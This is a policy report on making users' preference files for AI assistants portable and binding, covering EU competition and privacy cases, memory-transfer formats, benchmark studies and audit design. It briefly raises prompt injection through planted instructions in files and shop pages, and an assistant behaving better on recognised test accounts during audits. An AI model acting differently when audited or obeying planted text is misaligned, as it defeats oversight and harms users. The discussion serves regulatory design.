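In June 2024 Apple said it would not release three features in the EU that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. It blamed uncertainty about the DMA and said the interoperability rules could force it to weaken the security of its products. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after its US launch.

Regulators have little power over a gatekeeper's decision to withhold or delay a feature in Europe. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act gives rivals access to features that the gatekeeper's own products use, so if Apple does not offer a feature in Europe, rivals there have no access to request. A delay may also reflect real engineering work, because a company that must share a feature from launch has to build the access first.

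### Exclusion by contract

Until October 2025, AI companies could offer their assistants inside WhatsApp through an interface that Meta provides for businesses. On 15 October, Meta changed the contract terms to ban general-purpose assistants other than its own Meta AI, with full effect from 15 January 2026. The interface stayed open to airlines, shops and other businesses.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case to the new terms in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in December, before they took full effect (Italian Competition Authority, 2025).

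Meta said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). The Italian findings weaken this defence. *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots* (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, 2025) reports that chatbot messages were less than 1% of traffic, and that OpenAI had offered to contribute to the costs but received no answer.

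The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025 and told Meta in February that it might impose an emergency order. On 4 March Meta let the rival assistants back onto WhatsApp but charged them a fee, which the Commission concluded was at first sight equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It based the order on ordinary competition law because the DMA's rules on messaging cover rival messaging services but not assistants.

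By then Meta had changed its defence, and a spokesperson called the order "regulatory overreach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" (Asianet Newsable, *Meta to challenge EU order requiring free WhatsApp access*). The complaint is partly fair, since OpenAI can afford to pay, but the Commission was restoring terms that Meta had itself offered, and the order also helps much smaller companies. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, told reporters that Meta's first proposed fee was too high, which suggests that a lower one might have been acceptable (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

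The order lasts until the Commission decides the full case. Meta has challenged the order in court (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*).

### Security and privacy as grounds for refusal

A firm can also say that another law forbids the access. Suppose Ana asks Meta to export her Facebook messages to a new service. Her friends wrote half of them, and privacy law protects their data too. Meta could sincerely worry about her friends' privacy, or it could use their rights as an excuse to export very little.

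The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, are writing joint guidelines on how the DMA and the General Data Protection Regulation fit together. They published a draft in October 2025 and were still working on the final version in April 2026, two years after the duties began. Until the guidelines are final, a gatekeeper can more easily claim that the two laws conflict.

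When the Commission ordered Apple to open nine iPhone features in March 2025, it required the reasons for any security restriction to be independently verifiable, because a gatekeeper could otherwise abuse its discretion. A verifiable reason might be that an app failed a published test that its developer could repeat.

### How long correction took

In the table, time runs from when the duty applied, or from the firm's conduct if that came later.

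| Method | Case | Has a regulator corrected it? | Time | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | Banks' early requests to renew access | Yes, by changing the rule | Nearly 4 years | No EU-level fine |
| Extra steps | Apple's browser choice and default settings | Yes | 13 months | No fine |
| Poor quality | Banks' interfaces | Not fully; new law awaits a vote | Over 7 years by October 2026 | No EU-level fine |
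| Price | JPMorgan's data fees | No; the regulator may allow them | 13 months by August 2026 | None; the bank collects fees |
| Price | Meta's choice between consent and payment | Meta changed it after a fine | 22 months | €200 million, under appeal |
| Eligibility | Apple's app distribution terms | Not by July 2026 | 28 months by then | No fine by then |
| Withholding | Apple Intelligence in the EU | No; Apple released it later | 5 months' delay | No fine |
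| Contract | Meta's WhatsApp ban | By emergency order | 8 months | No fine; under appeal |
| Security | Nine iPhone features for connected devices | By a specification decision | 12 months to the decision | No fine; under appeal |

The Commission issued the WhatsApp order relatively quickly, partly because it used an emergency power and could simply tell Meta to bring back the old contract. The banks' obstacles lasted longer under a general ban, which supervisors in 27 countries had to apply to thousands of interfaces. These few prominent cases leave out firms that complied without a dispute, so they cannot show how common evasion is.

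### Why a published interface is easier to police

A change of wording in the Android decision made one of Google's duties harder to enforce without narrowing it. A phone needs a small file called a sound model to recognise a rival assistant's wake word. The Commission's draft would have required Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register their sound models. The final decision requires only that rivals have "the ability to enrol a sound model".

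Google could provide that ability through a public developer kit or an undocumented system function. Wolters Kluwer argues that the difference matters because an API is fixed, easy to find and testable from outside. A developer can call it, compare the response with the documentation and report any discrepancy to the Commission.

Without the API, someone has to measure whether the rival's wake word works as well as Gemini's. If the phone responded to Gemini's word 95% of the time and to the rival's 90% of the time, Google could say, perhaps correctly, that the rival's sound model is worse. The Commission would have to test both on several phones, with different voices and background noise, and then separate the effect of Android from that of the rival's software.

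The commentary borrows two terms for oversight from political science. In "fire alarm" oversight, outsiders watch what a firm publishes and complain when something is wrong. In "police patrol" oversight, the regulator looks for problems itself, which costs more and depends on its staff. The Android decision moves towards police patrol oversight, partly because Google has to publish fewer reports.

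Outcome rules can catch a company that publishes a perfectly documented API but leaves out what rivals need, which a rule requiring only the API would miss. The commentary gives this advantage less weight. The decision also keeps a general duty to provide well-documented APIs where they are relevant. The new EU payment rules combine the two approaches by requiring both an interface and performance equal to the bank's own service.

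### What an AI provider could do with a user's file

No law yet requires AI providers to accept users' files, but the cases of banks and platforms suggest at least four ways a provider could limit the effect of such a duty.

| Method | What could happen to the example file | Likely defence | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import but ignore | The file appears in Ana's settings, but the assistant rarely uses it | The assistant weighs many sources of context | Compare answers with and without the file |
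| Misread | The assistant applies the 50-euro limit to each item, so an 80-euro order of two items passes | The reading is reasonable | Test unclear cases, though the law would have to say which reading is right |
| Bury the setting | Ana has to find the import page deep in a menu and renew it every month | Renewal protects her privacy | Count the steps |
| Degrade the result | With a file active, the assistant is slower or loses access to some apps | Files make the system more complex | Compare many tasks on matched accounts |

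Burying the setting would be the easiest tactic to correct, because it closely resembles the extra steps that banks and Apple added, and an inspector could record it with a few screenshots. Ignoring the file would be harder to prove. If an assistant overlooked the 50-euro limit in 2% of purchases, an auditor who made 20 test purchases would have a 67% chance of seeing no failure, and would need 149 purchases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the provider then released a new model, the auditor would have to start again.

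Degrading the result would be the hardest to prove, because the auditor would have to show both that quality differed and that the provider, not the file, caused the difference. An instruction in the file such as "Answer briefly" can itself make an answer worse.

An outsider would find it hard to tell bad faith from ordinary error, since assistants already misapply preferences that their providers want them to follow. Providers also have more reason to ignore some preferences than others. A provider has little to gain from ignoring "use metric units", but it loses training data if it obeys "Do not train on my chats", and a spending limit would cost it money if it earned commission on purchases. Regulators would do well to start with the last two.

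AI providers could use the other methods too. ChatGPT already allows longer custom instructions on most paid plans than on the free one, and a provider could limit the length of an accepted file in the same way. A provider could also refuse every file that contains free text because of the risk of prompt injection. That risk is real, but it does not justify refusing the whole file, because the provider could still accept the lines that fit fixed fields.

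## Whether a file made for one assistant can govern another

A provider that wants to follow a user's file can still misapply it, because assistants store preferences in different forms and models interpret the same sentence differently. Some providers already let users import preferences from a rival, and researchers have measured some of the errors that occur when memory is transferred or a model changes.

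### Importing memory from a rival

Anthropic provides a prompt that users can paste into their old assistant to request a list of every stored memory, in their own words where possible. They then paste the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries they can review. The tool works on every plan, including the free one.

Gemini's version has two parts, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. One uses a similar prompt. The other lets people upload chat archives downloaded from ChatGPT and Claude, up to 5 GB per file, and continue those chats in Gemini. Google offered both first in the US and then in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* dates the UK announcement to 29 April 2026 and notes that business and under-18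 accounts are excluded. Meta now accepts chat archives from other services too, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026).

These transfers lose information at several points. The old assistant writes the list of memories, so it can leave things out. Gemini imports the text of old chats but not images, generated files or project files, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises a first conversation that "feels like your hundredth", but the company's help page warns that Claude may not always incorporate imported memories.

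Suppose Ana pastes the eight-line example file into Claude. Claude might not keep "I am vegetarian" because it has nothing to do with work, or "I have a heart condition" because Claude does not store health information by default. If she pastes the file into Gemini, "Do not train on my chats" is added as text in a new chat. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity, which it uses to train its models, and users have to manage that in their settings. Unless Ana also changes the setting, Google could train on the chat that contains her refusal.

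### Formats for carrying memory

Several groups want to replace copying and pasting with a common format. The software company MacPaw published the most developed proposal, Portable Memory, in July 2026. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) describes it as a folder of plain text files with one record per line, including a short profile that the assistant should always load. A product that receives the folder must keep even the records it does not understand and pass them on unchanged. Deletions are also stored as records, which the importing product applies first so that an old copy cannot restore something the user has erased.

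MacPaw defines four levels of conformance:

- **L0:** the product can export a valid folder.
- **L1:** it can import one and merge it with existing memory without losing anything.
- **L2:** when the user deletes an item, the product also deletes everything it derived from that item. MacPaw's badge requires at least this level.
- **L3:** it also keeps an audit trail and signs its deletion records.

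No level tests what an assistant does with a preference, so five fully conforming products could pass along Ana's 50-euro limit unchanged and all still exceed it.

*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026), a separate specification, puts everything in one structured file. Each entry has a type, such as "fact", "preference" or "instruction", the last of which covers how the user wants to be treated. Most of Ana's lines fit one of these types, but the spending limit would be an instruction in ordinary words, with no field for the amount. An entry can also list which programs may read, change or delete it, but these permissions do not control what an assistant does with Ana's money.

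The Human Context Protocol, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is a service that sits between an assistant and wherever the user's preferences are stored. Its three functions are to describe what kinds of preferences exist, search them and update them. In the design the lab published in March 2026, the service checks each request and releases only what the task needs, so an assistant booking a train would not receive Ana's heart condition. It also keeps what she said about herself separate from what a model inferred. These controls govern what the assistant can see, but the assistant still has to apply the preferences it receives.

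The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could carry any of this between an assistant and an outside memory store. It standardises how programs connect, but not how an assistant should interpret an instruction such as "Answer briefly". The Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025) surveyed five MCP memory services and found that none could use the conversations saved in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Outside services also could not read or edit the apps' own memory profiles. An assistant could therefore end up with two memories that disagree.

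| Project | Who is behind it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Memory import tools | Anthropic and Google | In use in Claude and Gemini |
| Model Context Protocol | Main AI services | Widely used for tools and data, but not to open the apps' own memory |
| Human Context Protocol | Stanford, with Consumer Reports' innovation lab | A reference version and trial uses |
| Portable Memory | MacPaw | Two versions from MacPaw and one product, its own Mnemos, by July 2026 |
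| Portable AI Memory | One developer, Daniel Gines | A published specification and reference version |

Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call adoption of their format "unproven". They also list two rivals, a separate Portable Agent Memory format and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A common format has little value until a large provider accepts it, and Anthropic's and Google's import tools still rely on pasted text and chat archives.

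### How a model uses a file

An accepted file goes through three steps before it affects an answer, and it can lose force at each one.

1. **The assistant puts the file into the model's context**, the text the model reads before it answers. When the Social Science Research Council examined ChatGPT, the app inserted the user's saved memories and text from an estimated 20 to 40 recent conversations. Eight lines are a small part of that.
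2. **The file competes with everything else.** The context also holds the provider's instructions and the current conversation, and training has given the model habits of its own. The experiments in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) show that supplying the right preference does not override an assistant's habits. Models had more trouble with preferences about actions, such as whether to ask first, than with preferences about the wording of replies. Line 7, "Never write to my contacts unasked", is about an action.
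3. **The model interprets the words.** One model may take "Answer briefly" to mean a sentence and another may take it to mean three paragraphs. The provider can change that interpretation by releasing a new model, even if Ana stays with the same assistant.

### What survives a change of model

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested whether one model could use memory that another had written. The study used 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that no model could guess them. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each turned the histories into memory, some as free-form notes and some in a fixed schema, where software sets the fields and the model only fills in the values. Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

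| Memory format | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

In this test, missing content in the notes mattered much more than unfamiliar wording. Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own because Qwen left out less. About 80% of the loss in accuracy from using notes came from the writing stage, and rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help.

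That favours a file Ana writes herself, since no model has to summarise it first. But importing it into Claude reintroduces that step, because Claude extracts what it considers key, so Ana has reason to keep her original. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes without the original history, the new model never reached 90% of the accuracy it had with notes it wrote itself. When Qwen could go back to the history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases.

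The experiment is limited because the models were small, the researchers designed the schema to fit the task, and the questions tested facts, which are easier to score than whether an answer was brief enough.

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used more varied memories. The researchers simulated twelve months of a person's life, including emails, calendar entries and tasks, and had a model derive 48 items from each simulated life. Most were simple facts, such as an employer's name, but six depended on the person's own definitions, such as counting anyone they had met a certain number of times recently as an "important contact". The researchers then changed the records, deleted some, altered the definitions, replaced the model or moved the memory to another product.

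At least 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct when the model was replaced. Items based on personal definitions made up only an eighth of the memory but accounted for 32 of the 41 failures. A preference such as "Only interrupt me for close friends" would be at greater risk than "I am vegetarian", because the assistant has to work out who counts as a close friend.

Changing a definition caused far more errors. A memory system that never detected the change gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. One that detected almost every change and had the small model Qwen3.5-9B work out the answer again was right for 6.7%. Stronger models did much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of changed definition items right when given every relevant record, although this sometimes meant reading more than 44,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for one item.

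Moving the memory to another product in MacPaw's format caused no loss in accuracy if the export included the links between each item and its sources. Without those links, the new product did not detect any later change. Xu and colleagues also found that every stored memory they measured could still reveal derived information after the person had withdrawn consent. MacPaw's L2 requirement addresses the similar problem of copies that survive a deletion.

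### How often models act on a preference

Remembering a preference is much easier for an assistant than acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented people. Each system was asked about a preference directly, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and in a separate session was given a task where it mattered, such as planning a spring picnic for someone allergic to pollen. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. Health preferences had the lowest average rate, so line 4 of Ana's file may be especially likely to be ignored.

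The researchers then examined 722 cases in which one memory system, running on the older model GPT-4o-mini, remembered a preference but did not act on it:

- In 31%, the system had not retrieved the relevant conversation for the task.
- In 53%, the model had the conversation but could not pick out the preference.
- In 16%, the model failed even when the researchers stated the preference outright.

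A short file that the assistant always reads should avoid most failures of the first two kinds, because Ana has already stated each preference in plain words. This is the best experimental argument for a user-written file over inferred memory. The remaining 16% might shrink with newer models, but a file could not prevent those failures.

*Leto* (2026) supports the same argument. It presents a memory system that gives the model a short standing profile of the user. In a test of preference following, the profile helped the model receive the relevant preference in 84% of cases, compared with 12–69% for other memory systems. The model followed the preferences it received only 64% of the time, compared with 32–56% with the other systems.

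Models also make the opposite mistake of following a preference when they should set it aside. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's request and stored preference were the same, but the preference suited only one of the two situations. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations properly in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs. In 71–92% of pairs, they applied the preference both times.

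In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A person with the same preference might well have wanted the urn coffee.

Lu and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately hard by excluding answers that hedged with one option for each situation, although a user might find such an answer helpful. But a stricter instruction changed the models' written answers less than it changed their choices between ready-made replies, so better wording in Ana's file may not solve the problem.

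PairPref also comes closest of these experiments to giving one file to several assistants, because every model received the same stored preferences. When choosing between ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 wrongly applied a stored preference in 11.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 14.7% and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in 18.4%. Consumer apps add their own instructions and memory, so the differences between apps could be larger.

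### Twenty rules at 95% each

Even if an assistant rarely breaks any one rule, it is less likely to follow every rule in a longer file. If it follows each rule 95% of the time and failures are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of following all the rules in a 20-rule file. For Ana's eight lines, the chance is about 66%.

Independence means that breaking one rule doesn't change the chance that the assistant will break another. That is an assumption, and real failures could be linked in either direction. If the assistant sometimes fails to load the file, it breaks every rule at once, and all the failures could fall in the same 5% of answers. It would then follow all 20 rules 95% of the time. If the rules conflict, following one can mean breaking another, as when a brief answer leaves out a health warning. In the worst case, every failure falls in a different answer, so 20 rules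 that each fail 5% of the time would leave no answer that follows all 20.

The calculation also assumes that all 20 rules matter every time. A question about train times may involve only three of them, and the chance of following all three is 86%. But the same arithmetic applies to one rule used repeatedly. If an assistant respects the 50-euro limit 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of handling 20 purchases above the limit without a breach. Assuming 95% is optimistic compared with the 64% in *Leto*, though a plain number should be easier to follow than a taste that the model has to apply to a new situation.

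### Which lines code can enforce

Code outside the model protects a spending limit against planted instructions, and it also avoids the problem of interpretation. A payment program that compares a price with 50 gives the same result on every purchase, whichever model is shopping. The example file divides roughly in half:

| Line | Main enforcer | What code can do | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
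| 1. Answer briefly | Model | Limit the number of words | Choosing what to leave out |
| 2. Use metric units | Model | Flag words such as "miles" | Knowing when to keep the original unit, as in a quotation |
| 3. I am vegetarian | Model | Check a grocery order against product labels | Suggesting suitable recipes and restaurants |
| 4. I have a heart condition | Model | Withhold the line from assistants that don't need it | Taking it into account in advice |
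| 5. You may read my calendar | Code | Open or block access | Using what it reads sensibly |
| 6. Never spend more than 50 euros without asking | Code | Hold the payment | Choosing what to buy |
| 7. Never write to my contacts unasked | Code | Hold the message | Drafting the message |
| 8. Do not train on my chats | Code | Leave the chats out of the training data | Nothing |

Code can enforce all four permission lines, but someone first has to turn Ana's sentences into settings. "Never spend more than 50 euros without asking" leaves open whether delivery counts and what happens when the price is in dollars. A model could propose a setting such as "50 euros per order, including delivery", and Ana could correct it before the code starts using it. She could then catch any misunderstanding once, during setup, instead of during a purchase.

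MemShift gives some support for this division of work. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote small programs to apply a person's definitions, accuracy on the changed items was 57 percentage points higher than when the model worked out each answer again. Exact rules written by the researchers raised it by 83 points. Some of the model's programs gave wrong values without crashing, so Ana has good reason to check the setting herself.

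The fixed-schema results suggest that a setting can move between assistants more reliably than a sentence. The new assistant still needs a matching control, though, and ChatGPT has none for line 6. A file isn't enough for line 5 either, because Ana's calendar service has to give each assistant its own access. She would have to approve the new assistant even if the file already records her permission. MacPaw's format sensibly leaves passwords and access keys out of exports, since anyone who stole a file containing them could open her accounts.

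Code inside one assistant also cannot detect what another is doing. If Ana set a limit of 200 euros a month and used three assistants, each could spend 200 before asking her. Her bank could better enforce the total.

The preference lines are harder to turn into settings. Ana could replace "Answer briefly" with "Use no more than 100 words", which any assistant could check by counting, but an assistant might then cut a health warning to stay within the limit.

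## What a duty on AI providers would have to say, and whom current law covers

Code can enforce all four permission lines in Ana's file, so lawmakers could require AI providers to obey them. Several laws already apply to AI assistants, but they require much less. They mostly give people copies of their data or make companies study the risks of their services.

### The GDPR and what an assistant infers

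Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people export personal data they "provided" to a company, if the company processes it by automated means with their consent or under a contract. EU privacy regulators said in 2017 that provided data includes what a company observes, such as someone's search history, but not what it infers from those observations.

AI memory mixes these kinds of data:

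- "I am vegetarian", which Ana typed into her custom instructions, is data she provided. So are her chats.
- "Probably anxious about her health", which the assistant concluded from months of questions, is an inference.
- "Planning a trip to Porto in May", which the system wrote after a chat about trains, is harder to classify. It repeats what Ana told the assistant, but in a summary she did not write.

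Users explicitly request only about 4% of ChatGPT's memories, so a provider could dispute that it has to export much of the rest. Anthropic exports all memory data anyway. A company that wanted to keep departing users could hand over their chats but withhold the conclusions it has drawn about them.

Ana's separate right of access does cover inferences, but it only entitles her to a copy, not to have it sent directly to a rival. Fenwick and colleagues call portability rights with this many conditions "super qualified". A file she wrote herself avoids the dispute because she provided every line.

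### The DMA's empty category

The DMA has a category for virtual assistants, but none of the 23 designated services is in it. Some respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted it to designate Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, according to the Commission's staff document.

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that this could cover ChatGPT and Claude. The definition fits a chatbot well if it opens the user's mailbox or orders groceries, but badly if it only answers questions. ICLE, a US law and economics think tank, points out that the Act does not cover an AI company whose product fits none of the Act's categories, however large the company becomes.

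The thresholds could also delay designation. Besides the required number of users, a company normally needs EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least 75 billion euros. After a market investigation, the Commission can still designate a company that misses these thresholds, as it did with Apple for iPadOS in 2024. It can also impose only some of the duties on a company that is likely to become entrenched. This option would suit a fast-growing assistant, but the Commission has never used it.

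In its April 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission promised to assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants. In August, it classified ChatGPT as a search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The DMA also covers search engines, so a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched", according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If that happened, OpenAI would have six months to start offering continuous export of ChatGPT user data, but it would not have to accept imported data.

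### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to:

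- assess and reduce risks to minors, elections, public security and users' mental well-being
- undergo independent audits
- give approved researchers data for studying those risks
- publish a repository of the ads it shows

It faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it fails.

The designation is based on search, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. For example, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), the Act should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when they discuss whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment.

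The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. But platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan argues that applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers are somebody else's content. Not calling ChatGPT a platform also appears to keep it outside Article 5f, which requires very large platforms to accept identity wallets.

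These duties could affect AI memory indirectly. If memory made an assistant reinforce a teenager's eating disorder, OpenAI might have to assess that risk, but it would choose the remedy. The Act also requires very large services to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. If that covers how ChatGPT ranks search results, Ana could turn personalisation off but not decide how it works.

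### Memory stored on the device

Some assistants keep their memory on the user's phone or computer. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies* that Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's cookie law, covers this memory because the assistant stores information on the user's device and reads it from there. Under that article, a company needs consent to do either, unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. EU and UK regulators have already said that the rule extends beyond cookies.

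The legal argument is persuasive, but Zhang and Zhu acknowledge that applying the rule could backfire. If local memory brings a heavier legal burden than cloud memory, companies have a reason to move memory to the cloud, which is usually worse for privacy. Zhang and Zhu suggest using the EU's pending reform of its digital laws to exempt memory needed to provide a service the user has requested.

The cookie rule also doesn't help with a user-held file, because it lets Ana stop an assistant from storing things on her phone but gives her no way to make the assistant read what she has put there.

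### US state laws

Utah's Digital Choice Act has been fully in force since 1 July 2026. A social media company must provide an interface that lets users share a common set of their data between the services they choose (Utah Code, *Data interoperability requirements*, 2026). This goes further than requiring a download option, but it applies only to social media. Amended definitions take effect in July 2027.

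The 2026 bills in Virginia and California that would have covered chatbots both stalled, and Kentucky's bill would not have required an AI company that received a user's data to use it. But general privacy laws in many states give residents the right to a copy of their data. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that in that state, this right includes a company's inferences about them.

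None of these laws, in Europe or the US, requires an AI provider to import a user's file. A legislator who wants to impose that duty would have to settle at least six points.

### Whom the duty binds

The law needs a definition that covers ChatGPT but not an airline's booking bot. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, drew a similar line in its inquiry into conversational agents, which focused on generative assistants and left out customer service chatbots that follow decision trees. The duty should fall on the company whose assistant the user signs up for, even if another company supplies the model.

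The DMA and the wallet law are precedents for exempting small providers, but the control argument applies to small assistants too. A duty limited to permissions partly solves this, because the work it requires depends on what the assistant can do. A start-up whose assistant cannot buy anything complies with the 50-euro limit automatically. It needs a payment check only when it adds purchases, and could build the check as part of that feature.

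### The format and who maintains it

Utah's model is lighter than the UK's single banking standard. Under the Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act*, a qualifying protocol must be publicly available and free of licence fees and patent restrictions. The state's consumer protection division can identify which protocols qualify, according to Digital Policy Alert. Engineers write the standard and an official checks it against the law, so the legislature does not have to choose file formats.

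An official format could fix a small number of fields, such as a purchase limit with an amount and a currency, and require providers to preserve any line they do not recognise, as MacPaw's format does. The maintainer could then add fields in numbered versions. This could address the likely objection that any official format will soon be out of date, since assistants have changed a great deal in two years and a list of approved fields could leave out new capabilities.

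Providers may also have a reason to adopt an open format without a mandate. The Commission agreed not to designate Gmail and Outlook.com under the DMA partly because email runs on open standards. An AI company facing designation could try the same argument.

### Lines the assistant must obey, and lines it must consider

English medical law already separates binding instructions from wishes. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse a particular treatment in advance, and the refusal binds doctors if the patient later loses the capacity to decide. Doctors must consider the patient's other written wishes, such as wanting care at home, but need not follow them. Nobody can use such a document to demand a treatment.

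The same division suits Ana's file. Lines 6, 7 and 8 are refusals that forbid spending, writing or training without permission. The provider would have to obey them, as California websites must obey an opt-out signal. Line 5, "You may read my calendar", sets a boundary. The assistant could choose not to read the calendar, but it could not move appointments.

The provider would only have to consider lines 1 to 4, so it could consider "Answer briefly" and still send five pages. The law could at least require steps that an inspector can check. The provider would have to give the model the current version of each relevant line, show Ana which lines it has taken in, and tell her when it cannot apply one. These checks would prove that the file arrived, but not that it made the answers any shorter.

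### What overrides the file

A file should be able to narrow what an assistant does, but not widen it. If Ana writes "Spend up to 5,000 euros without asking" and the provider asks before every purchase, the provider may keep asking. She also could not use the file to switch off the provider's safety rules, for example by telling the assistant to answer any question about explosives.

The law and other people's rights would also take priority over the file. Ana could not use it to waive her bank's identity checks, for example. A line such as "Record everyone who visits my kitchen" would affect guests who never agreed to it. Similarly, under Article 20 of the GDPR, exporting one person's data must not harm the rights of others.

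Providers could abuse this clause by calling any inconvenient line unsafe. It would help to apply the DMA's test for a gatekeeper's integrity measures, which must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", especially if providers also had to publish their overriding rules in advance. Some cases would still be awkward. For example, Claude's default on health information protects users but could remove line 4 from Ana's file.

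Obeying a refusal can also do harm. If Ana collapsed at home, her instruction "Never write to my contacts unasked" would stop the assistant from alerting her sister. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data when somebody's life depends on it, and a law on files could include the same exception. The exception would have to be narrow, or an assistant could excuse any wrong guess by citing an emergency.

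### Who may refuse, and on what ground

An AI provider could refuse individual lines of a file it receives on the terms PSD2 sets for banks that refuse access to apps, which means documenting its reasons and reporting to the supervisor. It could reject a line that does not fit the format, fails a signature check, contains an unlawful instruction or appears to contain a planted one, and it would have to accept the rest. Only the provider receiving the file should have this power, because a phone maker that stored the file could otherwise use the power against rival assistants.

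Security teams will object that they cannot wait for a regulator during an attack, and that detailed explanations would help attackers. The law could let them refuse immediately, give Ana a short reason and send the details to the regulator within a few days.

Regulators may also underrate the danger. In June 2026 a director in the Commission's digital department rejected the privacy, security and innovation arguments against intervening in the market for AI assistants and pointed to existing safeguards (Crofts, 2026, *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says*). An official who has already defended opening these systems may not be the best judge of whether a refusal to open them was reasonable.

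### How an auditor would test the 50-euro limit

Suppose the law allows an assistant to break a binding line less than 5% of the time. An auditor creates test accounts containing Ana's file and gives the assistant 59 shopping tasks that each cost more than 50 euros. If it asks for approval every time, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the assistant's failure rate is below 5%.

An assistant that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing each task, so its chance of passing all 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A clean result would therefore be surprising from an assistant that bad, and more surprising from a worse one. With 58 tasks the chance would be 5.1%, just over the usual 5% cut-off.

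A few changes to the numbers show how much the legal standard matters:

- A 5% failure rate is too high for payments, since one purchase in 20 could go through without approval. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean trials.
- If the assistant makes one mistake, the auditor can still show a rate below 5%, but needs 93 trials with no second mistake.
- A fairly good assistant can fail the audit by bad luck. One that breaks the limit 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure.

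The result applies only to the kinds of purchase tested, so fifty-nine orders for the same pair of shoes would show very little about other purchases. The auditor should draw tasks at random from a realistic mix, including prices in dollars, delivery fees that push a 48-euro order over the limit, and shop pages with hidden instructions.

Courts and regulators have precedents for this kind of testing. Hertz must check its opt-out process every quarter, and the Digital Services Act requires independent audits. The main objection is that each new model makes earlier results out of date. A provider could also recognise test accounts and make its assistant behave better in them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars during emissions tests.

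Both problems are smaller if ordinary code enforces the limit. The auditor can read the code and focus on whether any purchase can bypass it, and a new model would not change the code.

### A narrow duty and a broad one

A narrow duty would cover only the permission lines, and a broad one would cover the whole file.

| | Permissions only | Whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Example lines | 5–8 | 1–8 |
| Cost to providers | New checks on payments and messages | The same checks, plus loading four lines of text |
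| Cost to regulators | Trials, code and records | Also judging the quality of answers |
| Planted instructions | Fixed fields leave little room for them | Free text lets them in |
| Health data | None in the example | Line 4 |
| Help with switching | Little | Some, though Ana could retype four lines |

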